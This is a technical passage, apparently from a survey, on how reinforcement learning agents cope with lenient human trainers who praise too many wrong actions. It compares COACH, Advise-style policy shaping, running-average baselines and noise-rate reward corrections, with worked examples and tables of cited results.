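Suppose the agent has two actions and chooses the right one with probability q. Let θ be the logarithm of the odds, ln(q/(1 − q)). Under the COACH rule, θ changes by α(1 − q)f after the right action and by −αqf after the wrong one. If the average feedback is f₁ for the right action and f₂ for the wrong one, the average change is

q × α(1 − q)f₁ − (1 − q) × αqf₂ = αq(1 − q)(f₁ − f₂).

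Only the difference between the feedback for the two actions matters, so adding the same amount to both has no effect. With q = 0.9, for example, the agent receives the extra feedback for the right action nine times as often as for the other action, but each time it moves θ only one ninth as far.

The example trainer, who praises 95% of right actions and 60% of wrong ones, gives average feedback of +0.90 and +0.20. The difference is 0.70, so the agent improves on average, even though the trainer praises most of its mistakes. It improves 35% as fast as it would with a flawless trainer, whose average feedback for right and wrong actions differs by 2. Progress also slows when the agent already favours the wrong action. At q = 0.01, the average change is about 25 times smaller than at q = 0.5.

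The offset cancels only if the agent applies each signal to a single action. Real-time COACH, the practical version, copes with sparse feedback by also crediting earlier actions, using an eligibility trace whose weights shrink by a factor λ at each step. If feedback is exactly the advantage, this does no harm on average, because later feedback averages 0. With an offset c, an action followed by many more steps receives up to cλ/(1 − λ) extra, while an action that ends the episode receives no extra. For the example trainer and λ = 0.95, the extra is about 10, which again penalises the agent for reaching the goal.

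### Tests in simulation and on a robot

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with TAMER and Q-learning in a simulated grid, running each combination of algorithm and feedback 99 times. When the feedback equalled the advantage, COACH learned best, while TAMER failed to improve within 100 episodes in 29% of runs. When right moves earned +1 regardless of the agent's policy, TAMER did slightly better than COACH, and Q-learning did poorly because it found loops that earned praise. None of the simulated trainers praised wrong moves the way the example trainer does.

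In the robot study, one of the researchers taught five behaviours to a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that had a camera and chose an action every 33 milliseconds. The trainer used a game controller to give feedback of +1, +4 or −1. COACH learned each behaviour in less than two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler ones, such as following a ball, but neither of the two that built on earlier lessons, such as going back and forth between a ball and a cylinder.

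TAMER also unlearned a behaviour because of praise. The trainer first taught the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, using many rapid rewards that added up to a large value, and then to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded it once, and it then moved forward. TAMER had predicted a much larger value for staying still, so the single reward lowered that prediction below the one for moving forward.

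COACH avoids this problem because praise always strengthens the action it follows. But this also means COACH cannot treat weak praise as a sign that an action was poor. If a trainer praises good actions strongly and poor ones weakly, praise strengthens both each time the agent takes them, and the agent improves only because the good ones gain more.

The robot also used a different update from the one in the convergence result. The program changed the chosen action's preference score directly, instead of following the gradient of the policy. With two actions, this makes the average change in the right action's lead

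α[qf₁ − (1 − q)f₂].

An offset c now contributes αc(2q − 1), which favours whichever action the agent already chooses more often. For the example trainer, the average change is proportional to 1.10q − 0.20, so once the probability of the right action falls below about 18%, feedback tends to lower it further, even if the agent samples its actions. The expert trainer avoided this by giving less praise as the robot improved, but an untrained person might not.

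### Acting predictably or sampling actions

A robot that samples a new action 30 times a second may twitch between moving forward and turning, so the trainer cannot tell which movement it is learning. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) therefore made their agent always take its most probable action. Their algorithm, Deep COACH, uses a neural network to learn from images in the video game Minecraft.

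They write that COACH chooses its actions in the same way. But the published algorithm for Real-time COACH samples actions from the policy, and the policy described for the simulated comparison is also stochastic. The account of the robot study leaves unclear how the robot chose its actions. Michael Littman is an author of both papers, so the later one may describe the original program more accurately than the published algorithm does.

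The difference matters when a trainer praises too much. An agent that always takes its preferred action can get stuck on a wrong one, as a TAMER agent can. It never gets feedback on the right action, so the average change in θ is −αqf₂. With the example trainer, f₂ is +0.20, so the agent's preference for the wrong action keeps growing. The longer this continues, the more criticism it would take to reverse that preference.

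Arumugam and colleagues acknowledge that the theory requires sampling actions, but argue that it is a significant drawback if the trainer cannot interpret the agent's behaviour. They also want the agent to respond visibly to feedback, so they add a term that rewards the policy for keeping its action probabilities nearly equal (entropy regularisation), which lets a few signals change which action is most probable. At the strength they used, a simplified two-action agent stuck on the wrong action would settle at a probability of about 56% for that action, instead of approaching 100%. A short run of criticism could then change its choice, but the average feedback would still favour the wrong action.

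Deep COACH learned to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room in 10 to 15 minutes, with fewer than 100 signals. Ordinary COACH, using a simpler model of the images, failed at both tasks and sometimes became "locked" into repeating one action whatever the trainer did. The only two trainers were co-authors of the paper, and they mostly gave criticism early in the gold block task. An agent that always takes its preferred action is safest with trainers like these, because they quickly criticise mistakes. The experiment provides little evidence about trainers who praise mistakes.

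### Early commitment during short training

An offset cancels only on average, even if the agent samples its actions. A person may give a few hundred signals in a session, and the first few can determine which actions the agent tries next.

Policy-gradient methods often subtract a number called a baseline from each reward before learning from it. Adding 1 to every reward has the same effect as using a baseline of −1, so experiments with low baselines show what a trainer's positive bias could do. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) gave an agent a choice between two actions, which always earned 1 and 0. A baseline of −1 turned these rewards into 2 and 1, so taking either action made the agent more likely to take it again. In 100 runs of 200 steps, the agent ended up with the wrong action 5%, 14% and 22% of the time at successively larger learning rates.

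An offset raises the variance of the updates, and baselines are usually said to help by reducing it. Chung and colleagues showed that a baseline can also affect which action the agent settles on. In a task with three actions, they compared a higher and a lower baseline that produced exactly the same variance. All 15 plotted runs reached the best action with the higher baseline, but some settled on the second best with the lower one. This happened because the agent kept strengthening whatever it had just done, which they call committal behaviour. They saw it again in a grid with four rooms, where an agent with a low baseline got stuck before it had learned to reach any of the goals.

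These experiments used natural policy gradient, which takes much larger steps than COACH when the policy is close to certain. For the ordinary gradient, Chung and colleagues prove that an agent with two actions eventually learns the better one, though they found it could stay near the wrong one for a long time. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends the long-run guarantee to any constant learning rate, without a baseline. Early commitment under the ordinary gradient therefore only delays learning, though the delay may be longer than a human trainer is willing to wait.

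The example trainer's bias is also less extreme than the bias in the experiment with a baseline of −1. Apart from scale, average feedback of +0.90 and +0.20 is equivalent to rewards of 1 and 0 with a baseline of about −0.29. This trainer criticises 40% of wrong actions, whereas the wrong action in the experiment always earned the same positive amount.

### Subtracting a running average

The easiest baseline to use with a human trainer is the running average of their feedback. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh give the rule for an agent that keeps a preference score H for each action:

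H(x) ← H(x) + α(f − f̄)(1 − π(x)) for the action it took

H(y) ← H(y) − α(f − f̄)π(y) for every other action y.

Here the baseline f̄ is the average feedback so far. A textbook passage in McGill University course material (2023) describes a test with ten actions in which the experimenters raised all rewards by 4. The shift did not affect an agent that used this baseline, but an agent without a baseline chose the best action much less often.

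The table shows how the baseline would change the example trainer's feedback, once the running average has caught up with the agent's behaviour.

| Agent's behaviour | Running average | Praise counts as | Criticism counts as | Average for right action | Average for wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half right, half wrong | 0.55 | +0.45 | −1.55 | +0.35 | −0.35 |
| Almost always wrong | 0.20 | +0.80 | −1.20 | +0.70 | 0 |
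| Almost always right | 0.90 | +0.10 | −1.90 | 0 | −0.70 |

While the agent is still trying both actions, wrong ones now receive negative feedback on average, so it is less likely to settle on a wrong action. Criticism also counts about 3.4 times as much as praise, which is close to the right weight because between four and five pieces of this trainer's praise offset one piece of criticism. The variance of the update falls by about a third.

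The baseline would also help an agent that always takes its preferred action. If the agent is stuck on a wrong action, the baseline makes praise and criticism average out to 0, so they no longer strengthen the mistake. The agent will eventually try the right action by chance and receive feedback far above the running average.

If a trainer only praises and the program ignores silent steps, the running average is 1 and each piece of praise counts as 0, so the agent learns nothing. The program has to include silence in the average as 0. If half the actions are right and the trainer praises those and ignores the rest, the average is 0.5 and silence counts as −0.5. If the trainer only criticises the wrong half, silence counts as +0.5. The baseline therefore gives silence the right sign for both trainers, much as I-SABL does. But COACH now updates the policy even when the trainer is silent, so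 if a trainer stops praising because the agent has learned the task, silence counts as mild criticism until the average falls.

Research on learned baselines supports subtracting the reward an agent would normally receive from the reward it actually receives. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that natural policy gradient reaches the best policy if the baseline is the expected reward in each state. This baseline works by making the updates less aggressive, and the variance can be unbounded with or without it.

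*Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber, 2017) tested such a baseline with overgenerous ratings. A translation program was trained on simulated scores between 0 and 1, while a second network learned to predict each score and its prediction was subtracted from the actual one. The most generous rater turned a score of 0.3 into 0.74 and 0.6 into 0.88. Ratings this generous did not reduce the program's improvement in Chinese-to-English translation and reduced it by only 7% in German-to-English. Random variation as large as that among real raters reduced the improvement by about 30%. Nguyen and colleagues did not run the same test without the baseline, so their results don't show how much it contributed. Their generous rater also never scored a worse translation above a better one.

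Using a baseline is less straightforward when an agent reuses old experience, as Deep COACH does. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) analyses a family of methods that learn from another policy's actions, and finds that shifting the baseline can have the same effect as training the agent to imitate that policy. Excess praise for stored actions could similarly make an agent repeat its own past behaviour. Deep COACH tries to correct for the age of its data by comparing each action's current probability with its earlier one. This correction assumes that the agent sampled the action at random, but the agent chose it deterministically.

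Chung and colleagues describe a way to learn from one policy while acting on another. They prove that an agent choosing among a fixed set of actions learns the best one with any bounded baseline, provided it keeps trying every action often enough and weights each result using the true probability of having chosen that action. A robot could therefore usually take its preferred action, so that people can follow what it is doing, and occasionally take a random one. However, signals for rarely chosen actions would carry large weights, so one mistaken piece of praise could have a big effect.

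### False praise that depends on the action

All of these corrections remove only what the feedback for different actions has in common. With more than two actions, the average change in an action's preference under COACH is proportional to

π(x) × (average feedback for x − average feedback for all the agent's actions).

The agent therefore moves towards the action with the highest average feedback. The example trainer praises every wrong action at the same rate, so the right action still has the highest average. But suppose this trainer finds one wrong action endearing, such as a robot waving at a toy it should pick up, and praises it 98% of the time. Waving then averages +0.96, compared with +0.90 for picking up the toy, so COACH will learn to wave instead.

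Even if the trainer praised the wave only 94% of the time, the difference between the two actions would be 0.02 instead of 0.70. The agent would then learn to tell them apart about 35 times more slowly, with or without a baseline.

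## Policy shaping: estimating how reliable the trainer is

COACH makes an action more likely every time the trainer praises it, even if the trainer is often wrong. Policy shaping treats praise as evidence that an action is right, and gives it less weight if the trainer makes many mistakes. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) introduced the approach with an algorithm called Advise, which describes a trainer by a single number, C, the probability that a piece of feedback is correct.

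SABL, which infers the right action from praise, criticism and silence, has a similar parameter, its error rate ε (C = 1 − ε). Advise ignores silence, and Griffith and colleagues designed it for agents that also learn from a programmed reward.

### How Advise works

For each action in each state, Advise subtracts the number of criticisms from the number of praises. If the result is Δ, and the action was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, then

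P(action is right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

With C = 0.8, one piece of praise raises the probability that an action is optimal from 50% to 80%, and a second raises it to 94%. A criticism cancels one piece of praise. With C = 0.5 the feedback has no effect, and with C below 0.5 praise lowers the probability.

This formula judges each action separately. In their experiments, Griffith and colleagues assumed that only one action in each state is right, so praise for one action is also evidence against the others. The probability that action x is right is then proportional to

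C^Δ(x) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions).

Dividing by a factor shared by all the actions leaves (C/(1 − C))^Δ(x). With C = 0.8, each extra piece of praise makes an action four times as likely relative to the others.

Advise multiplies these probabilities by those from the agent's own learning and rescales the results to add up to 1. Griffith and colleagues used Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a range of plausible values for each action's long-run reward. The agent draws many samples from these ranges and counts how often each action comes out best. If the agent's experience gives left a 70% chance and right a 30% chance, one piece of praise for right (with C = 0.8) changes the odds from 0.7 : 0.3 to 0.7 : 1.2, so the agent now goes right 63% of the time.

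### Tests with simulated trainers

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, with a simulated trainer. They compared it with three methods that turn feedback into a number. Reward shaping adds the number to the reward, action biasing adds it to an action's estimated value when the agent chooses, and control sharing sometimes selects the action based on feedback alone. In the table, 0 means the method did no better than learning from the reward alone, and 1 means it earned the highest possible total reward over 300 games. "Moderate" feedback came after half of the actions and was correct 80% of the time.

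| Method | Pac-Man, perfect feedback | Frogger, perfect feedback | Pac-Man, moderate | Frogger, moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Action biasing | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Reward shaping | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 | 0.07 | −0.18 | 0.01 |

The comparison favours Advise somewhat, because it used the true value of C, while the other methods kept settings tuned for perfect feedback. But those settings also depend on the size of the task. In a larger Frogger game with 33,360 states, the other three methods had almost no effect, while Advise still helped.

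Griffith and colleagues also tested Advise with wrong estimates of C. When the true value was 0.8, an estimate of 0.55 removed nearly all the benefit, while an estimate of 1.0 made the agent learn faster than the correct value did. They warn, however, that overestimating C can lead to a worse policy, especially when feedback is rare.

Overestimating C is riskier with a lenient trainer. The simulated trainer's feedback was correct except when random noise reversed it, so false praise was no more likely than false criticism.

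### Tests with people

Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, had 26 people judge videos of Pac-Man and set C to 0.7 for every person. On one board, the agent's average score was 426 without feedback, 444 with a simulated trainer's feedback and 462 with people's feedback. On a second board, the scores were 354, 372 and 413. The agent scored higher with people's feedback because they approved of several ways to win, while the simulated trainer approved of only one and criticised the rest.

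Cederborg and colleagues then asked half the participants to praise an action only if they were sure it was the best, and the other half to praise any reasonably good action. Feedback from the first group led to scores of 447 and 371, compared with 459 and 410 for the second. Asking people to praise less can therefore make their feedback less useful, at least in a game with many good moves.

However, the scores don't show that the praise was accurate. When the researchers replaced the feedback with praise for every action in the videos, the agent did significantly better than with criticism for every action. The researchers had played the recorded games themselves, much better than a random player would, so even indiscriminate praise steered the agent towards decent moves. If the praise had gone to an agent that was still moving at random, it would have reinforced random moves.

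### Estimating C during learning

Small differences in a trainer's reliability can matter a lot. In *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (Cruz, Magg and colleagues, 2019), a simulated trainer told a cleaning robot what to do on a quarter of its steps. When 80% of the advice was right, the robot did little better than it would have alone. When 95% was right, it did almost as well as with perfect advice.

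*Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) extends Advise to estimate C as feedback arrives. For each action in each state, the program does the following:

1. It starts with C = 0.5.
2. It calculates P, the probability that the action is right, from the feedback, the current C and the policy the agent has learned from the reward.
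3. It updates C to (P × praises + (1 − P) × criticisms)/(praises + criticisms).
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until C stops changing.

The program then averages these estimates over the states and actions the agent encounters, to get one C for the trainer.

This method depends on the agent's own learning. Suppose a state has two actions, and the trainer has praised one of them eight times out of ten and never judged the other. With this same feedback, C settles at about 0.8 if the agent's policy gives the praised action a 70% chance, but at about 0.2 if the policy gives it a 30% chance. In the second case, the method treats the trainer as usually wrong.

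With several trainers, the program multiplies their evidence. Praise from a trainer with C = 0.9 makes an action nine times as likely relative to the other actions, while praise from one with C = 0.2 makes it a quarter as likely. Yamagata and colleagues tested this in Pac-Man with eight simulated trainers, whose true values of C ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. Each trainer judged about 20% of the actions. All eight estimates converged to the true values, and the agent learned faster than it did without feedback or with C fixed at 0.8 for every trainer.

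In tests with one trainer at a time, a trainer with C = 0.2 was about as useful as one with C = 0.8, because the program learned to reverse the feedback. When the program's estimate of C was fixed at 0.8, unreliable trainers did severe harm.

Yamagata, Santos-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) tested an earlier version of the method on a more practical problem in *Online Feature Selection for Activity Recognition Using Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Feedback*. They used cameras and motion detectors as two "trainers" for a wearable device that had to save power while recognising what its wearer was doing. Both estimates of C rose as the device learned, because the feedback increasingly agreed with the device's policy. A rising estimate can therefore mean that the agent has improved rather than the trainer.

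*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a method that also estimates each trainer's reliability during learning, and requests feedback where the answer is expected to be most informative. This saves the trainers effort, but the method still describes each trainer by a single value of C.

### What a single number does to a lenient trainer

The example trainer praises 95% of right actions and 60% of wrong ones, so their feedback is correct for 95% of right actions and 40% of wrong ones. If half of the judged actions are right, the average is C = 0.675. Advise then multiplies the odds that an action is right by about 2.1 for each piece of praise and divides them by 2.1 for each criticism. The correct factors are about 1.6 for praise and 8 for criticism, so Advise gives too much weight to this trainer's praise and far too little to their criticism.

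The average also depends on how good the agent is. The table shows the C that a program would calculate for this trainer if it had a record of which actions were right.

| Share of judged actions that are right | C | Praise multiplies the odds by | Criticism divides the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.455 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 25% | 0.54 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 0.675 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 90% | 0.895 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
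| Correct factors, whatever the share | | 1.6 | 8 |

If fewer than 18% of the judged actions are right, C falls below 0.5 and the program reverses the feedback, even though this trainer praises right actions more often than wrong ones. When 90% are right, the program gives praise more than five times the weight it should have in the odds.

Choosing a better C wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose the agent has tried a wrong action 100 times and received 60 praises and 40 criticisms, so Δ is 20. It has tried the right action 20 times and received 19 praises and one criticism, so Δ is 18. For every C above 0.5, Advise gives the wrong action a higher probability of being right.

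### Weighing praise and criticism separately

The solution is to replace C with the two praise rates, a for right actions and b for wrong ones. If an action has received m praises and n criticisms, and each signal is independent once we know whether the action is right, then the probability of that feedback is

a^m × (1 − a)^n if the action is right

b^m × (1 − b)^n if the action is wrong.

Dividing the first by the second gives the two-rate update:

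new odds = old odds × (a/b)^m × ((1 − a)/(1 − b))^n.

If a = C and b = 1 − C, the two factors are C/(1 − C) and its inverse, which gives Advise's formula for a single action. If exactly one action in a state is right, the program multiplies the two factors together for each action, multiplies the result by the probability from the agent's own learning, and rescales as before.

The update is easier to follow in logarithms. For the example trainer, praise adds ln(0.95/0.60) = 0.46 to an action's score and criticism subtracts ln(0.40/0.05) = 2.08. The wrong action, with 60 praises and 40 criticisms, scores about −56, while the right action, with 19 praises and one criticism, scores +6.7.

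An action's score rises in the long run only if the trainer praises it more than 82% of the time, whereas Advise requires more than 50%. The 82% threshold lies between this trainer's praise rates for wrong actions (b = 0.60) and right actions (a = 0.95), so right actions gain and wrong ones lose. The designer doesn't need to know b exactly, because with a = 0.95, any assumed b between about 0.15 and 0.95 keeps the threshold between those rates. However, a wrong b makes the program too confident or not confident enough.

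When a task has too many states to count feedback for each one, a neural network can estimate y, the probability that an action is right. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz trained such a network with a single C in *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*. For a lenient trainer, the designer could instead set the probability of praise to ya + (1 − y)b and train the network to make the observed feedback as likely as possible. Wei and colleagues cite a study of aerial photographs in which a network learned better when its training allowed for different error rates in the two kinds of label.

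Their results show that an agent may gain little when a single C is low. On a simulated robot arm, averaged over 100 random settings, perfect feedback improved learning by 16% compared with using the reward alone. Feedback that was 75% correct improved it by 4%, and feedback that was 60% correct made it 2% worse. Neither the 4% gain nor the 2% loss was significant. The program was given the true C in every case.

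### Why the share of praise cannot reveal the bias

The two-rate update requires a and b, which the program cannot estimate from the share of praise alone. A share of about 70%, like the 69.8% in Sophie's Kitchen, fits both an accurate trainer of a good agent and a lenient trainer of a poor one. The agent should keep most of its behaviour in the first case and change most of it in the second.

This is an identification problem because the share of praise is one number that depends on three unknowns (a, b and the share of right actions). More feedback measures the 70% more precisely but doesn't show which combination of the three produced it. If a program's initial estimates slightly favor a reliable trainer, it may also reinforce its own mistake by counting praise as evidence that the actions were right, and then counting those actions as evidence that the trainer is accurate.

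A designer can break the tie by showing the trainer some actions already known to be right or wrong. If the trainer praises 60 of 100 wrong actions, b is about 0.60, with a standard error of 0.05. If a is known, even 20 wrong actions would usually be enough to put the threshold in the right place. Estimating a from a small sample is riskier. With a sample of 20 right actions, the example trainer has a 36% chance of praising them all, which would give an estimate of a = 1. The program would then rule out any action after a single criticism, so it should never set a to exactly 1.

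A reward from outside can also help, as in Yamagata and colleagues' method. But their program averages its estimates for right and wrong actions into one C, which discards the difference between a and b. It could instead use P to estimate the two praise rates separately. REPaIR, which uses the reward to check feedback on particular actions, can also improve on a single C. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues found that when simulated feedback was correct in only 40% of states, policy shaping did significantly better with REPaIR than with any of the ten fixed values of C they tried.

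Without a reward, the program can compare the feedback for different actions in the same state. Suppose there are four actions, and the example trainer judges each many times. The praise rates would be about 95%, 60%, 60% and 60%. Their average of 69% is not very informative, but the individual rates show that one action stands out. If the program can assume that exactly one action is right and that the trainer treats the wrong ones alike, it can work out both a and b. But the agent has to keep trying actions that seem wrong, and the trainer has to keep judging them.

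Repeated feedback is less useful if the trainer makes the same mistake every time. Cederborg and colleagues note that a person who misjudges an action once is more likely to misjudge it again, which breaks the assumption that signals are independent. Scherf, Turan and Koert (2022), in *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, found a related problem with simulated advice about which action to take. Their program checked whether the advice in each state was consistent and whether it had led to high rewards. When the advice in one state was wrong in varying ways, an agent using these checks learned faster than one that trusted all advice less over time. When the advice was always wrong in the same way, the checks gave no discernible advantage.

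### When all the trainers are lenient

Several trainers can expose one another's mistakes if they make different ones. *MTIRL* (Guo, Norman and Gerding, 2022) uses this to estimate reliability without any reward. It combines the trainers' votes on an action, giving more weight to trainers with higher estimated reliability. It then raises the estimate for trainers who agreed with the result and lowers it for the others. In a simulated grid task with five trainers who were right 70% of the time on average, the agent got about 90% of the way to the best solution, compared with about 70% with a single trainer.

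The method assumes that more than half of the trainers do better than chance. The example trainer does better than chance on average when half the judged actions are right, but only 40% of their feedback on wrong actions is correct. If five such trainers judge a wrong action independently, a majority will praise it 68% of the time. Adding more such trainers makes this mistake more likely, and with 51 it happens about 93% of the time.

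Weighting trainers by how often they agree with the majority can also undervalue an accurate trainer. Suppose four lenient trainers like the one in the example and one who never makes a mistake judge the same actions, half of which are right. If every vote counts equally, each lenient trainer agrees with the majority 83% of the time and the accurate one only 76%, so the program will start to give the accurate trainer's votes less weight.

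The votes are still useful if the program uses the number of trainers who praised an action, not just the majority vote. Out of five lenient trainers, an average of 4.75 will praise a right action and 3 will praise a wrong one. With enough actions, a two-rate model could separate right actions from wrong ones and estimate a and b, if the trainers make mistakes independently and praise right actions more often.

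This would also fail if all the trainers found the same wrong action endearing, such as the robot's waving, and praised it 95% of the time. Their votes on waving would then look exactly like their votes on a right action, however many trainers there were.

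## Correcting rewards with known or estimated error rates

Policy shaping uses the praise rates a and b to turn feedback into probabilities. A designer can also use these rates to replace the feedback with corrected rewards, which average out to what a trainer who made no errors would have given. Almost any reinforcement learning algorithm can learn from the corrected rewards without changes.

*Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) developed this correction for agents whose rewards come from faulty sensors, inconsistent instructors or people trying to mislead them. It adapted the method from *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013), which covers training a classifier, such as a spam filter, on examples that are sometimes mislabeled. Both papers allow errors to be more common in one direction than the other, as they are with a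 lenient trainer.

### Choosing values that average out correctly

Suppose a flawless trainer would give +1 for every right action and −1 for every wrong one. The program needs a value P for the actual trainer's praise and a value N for their criticism, such that

aP + (1 − a)N = +1

bP + (1 − b)N = −1.

The first equation makes right actions average +1, and the second makes wrong actions average −1. The solution is

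P = (2 − a − b)/(a − b)

N = −(a + b)/(a − b).

For the example trainer (a = 0.95, b = 0.60), the corrected reward is 0.45/0.35 ≈ +1.29 for praise and −1.55/0.35 ≈ −4.43 for criticism. The average reward is then 0.95 × 1.29 − 0.05 × 4.43 ≈ +1 for right actions and 0.60 × 1.29 − 0.40 × 4.43 ≈ −1 for wrong ones.

The formulas subtract the trainer's hidden offset (a + b − 1, here 0.55) from the feedback and divide the result by a − b (here 0.35). Dividing every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which behaviour is best, so an agent with only this trainer would learn the same behaviour from the subtraction alone.

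The division matters when an agent learns from several sources. Suppose a strict trainer praises 60% of right actions and 5% of wrong ones. Their feedback for a right action averages +0.20, the same as the example trainer's average for a wrong one. If the two trainers taught the same robot in different rooms, the robot would value these two actions equally. After the correction, the right action averages +1 and the wrong one −1.

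Wang and colleagues extend the method to rewards with more than two levels. The program then needs a confusion matrix, a table of how often each true reward appears as each observed one. It solves one equation per level, which works as long as the matrix is invertible. With several levels, errors can make a worse action earn a higher average reward than a better one, and the correction restores the right order. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) generalises the matrix to continuous rewards.

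However, the correction uses the same matrix for every action, so it fails if the trainer is especially likely to praise a particular wrong action. If the trainer in the example praised a robot for an endearing but wrong wave 98% of the time, waving would average about +1.17 after the correction, more than any right action.

Natarajan and colleagues also describe a way to use the error rates without changing the labels. A classifier that predicts praise normally counts an action as right if the predicted probability of praise is above 50%. They move this cut-off to (a + b)/2, which is 77.5% for the example trainer. The corrected rewards for an action praised exactly that often would average 0.

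In their tests on six standard data sets, reversing 30% of positive labels and 10% of negative ones usually led to about the same accuracy as reversing 20% of each. The exception was a set of thyroid data, where the accuracy of the unbiased correction fell from 88% to 80%. The unequal errors leaned towards negative labels, like those of a trainer who criticises too much.

### How many signals the correction needs

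As b approaches a, the corrected values become very large. The table shows this for trainers who praise 95% of right actions. The last column gives the number of signals needed per action for the gap between right and wrong actions to be four times its standard error.

| Wrong actions praised | Praise counts as | Criticism counts as | Standard deviation for a wrong action | Signals per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
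| 5% | +1.11 | −1.11 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 30% | +1.15 | −1.92 | 1.4 | 10 |
| 60% | +1.29 | −4.43 | 2.8 | 38 |
| 80% | +1.67 | −11.67 | 5.3 | 148 |
| 90% | +3.00 | −37.00 | 12.0 | 880 |

The correction doesn't change how many signals the agent needs to tell the actions apart, because it multiplies the gap and the random variation by the same factor. But very large values can disrupt learning. With b = 0.90, one mistaken criticism of a right action cancels about 12 pieces of praise, so the agent has to learn in small steps.

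Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning with corrected rewards converges, with probability 1, to the best policy for the true rewards. The proof assumes a finite task, known error rates and a learning rate that shrinks at a suitable pace. Their upper bound on the number of samples a related algorithm needs is proportional to 1/(a − b)², a factor of about 8 for the example trainer.

They also suggest averaging the raw and corrected rewards to reduce the variation. With equal weights, the example trainer's feedback would average +0.95 for right actions and −0.40 for wrong ones. A learner whose predictions start at 0 would still tend to abandon wrong actions, and each criticism would count as −2.71 instead of −4.43.

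### Estimating the error rates by majority vote

A designer rarely knows the error rates a and b in advance, so Wang and colleagues estimate them from repeated observations of the same action in the same state. Their method applies to praise and criticism as follows.

1. The program stores the feedback for each action in each state.
2. It takes the most common signal as the true judgement of that action.
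3. It estimates a as the share of praise among all the feedback for actions it has classed as right, and b as the share of praise for those it has classed as wrong.
4. It recalculates the corrected values, and repeats these steps as more feedback arrives.

This requires the true judgement of an action in a given state to stay the same. Otherwise errors are indistinguishable from real changes in judgement, which happen, for example, when a trainer judges an action relative to the agent's recent behaviour, as COACH assumes.

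Majority voting fails for the example trainer because they praise wrong actions more than half the time. More feedback makes the result worse, as it does with votes from several lenient trainers. With 101 signals, the vote classes a wrong action as right about 98% of the time.

Eventually the program classes every action as right. If half of the judged actions are actually right, it estimates a as 0.775 and can't estimate b, because it classes no actions as wrong. If b stays at its initial value of 0, praise counts as +1.58 and criticism as −1. Wrong actions then receive an average reward of +0.55, compared with +0.20 before the correction. The estimate of b can't exceed 50%, because the program classes an action as wrong only if praise isn't the more common response.

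*Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (2014) estimates each error rate without relying on a vote, using the lowest probability of the corresponding label across all examples. For a trainer, b would be the lowest praise rate of any action, and a would be the highest. This can work when b is above 50%, provided at least one action is clearly right and another clearly wrong. It needs a lot of feedback, though, because the lowest of many rough estimates is usually too low. With 20 wrong actions that the example trainer has judged 25 times each, the lowest praise rate would be about 42% on average, compared with the true 60%.

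Another estimate, in *High-dimensional Learning with Noisy Labels* (2024), requires knowing the share of examples in each class. For a trainer's feedback, that is the share of right actions, one of the unknowns that make bias hard to identify.

### Tests on games

Wang and colleagues' main tests used rewards from games, not human feedback. In CartPole, an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and earns +1 for each step, up to 200. The researchers changed some of these rewards to −1, which amounts to false criticism rather than false praise.

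With 70% of the rewards reversed, each step earned −0.4 on average, so an agent that treated the rewards as accurate would do best to let the pole fall quickly. Q-learning scored 57 with the uncorrected rewards, 178 with the correction and known error rates, and 172 with the correction and estimated rates. The last result is surprising because a majority vote would have given −1 as the true reward.

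They also trained agents on Atari games with reward errors that were sometimes equally common in both directions and sometimes not. The table shows the average improvement over uncorrected rewards across five games.

| Noise level | Known error rates | Estimated error rates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 85% |
| 30% | 120% | 81% |

The results behind these averages vary widely by game. With 30% noise and estimated error rates, the score in Carnival rose from 920 to 4,094, but in Seaquest it fell from 409 to 262.

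The test most like false praise used a small artificial task in which only one state gave a reward of 1 and the others gave 0. The error rates changed during training, and the estimates kept up because the program used only recent observations. At one stage, 30% of the zeros appeared as 1 and 20% of the ones appeared as 0. Most of the zeros were still reported correctly, so the majority vote could work.

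### What a fixed shift does without correction

A constant shift in the rewards can change which behaviour is best if the agent can end the episode, as in Knox and Stone's grid. *Stable but Wrong* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested how such a shift affects an agent that has already learned its task.

They trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop forward, using the true reward for the first million steps. They then subtracted 1 from every reward for another 250,000 to one million steps, but still measured performance by the true reward. The table shows the average over five runs.

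| Steps with shifted reward | True total reward per episode | Fall from before the shift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,193 | |
| 250,000 | 2,046 | 36% |
| 500,000 | 1,990 | 38% |
| 750,000 | 2,250 | 30% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,862 | 42% |

The program's updates to the robot's policy neither stopped nor broke down numerically, so a designer who checked only for those failures would have missed the decline. Zhang and colleagues caution that they did not measure convergence strictly, so they cannot say whether the robot had settled on the worse behaviour.

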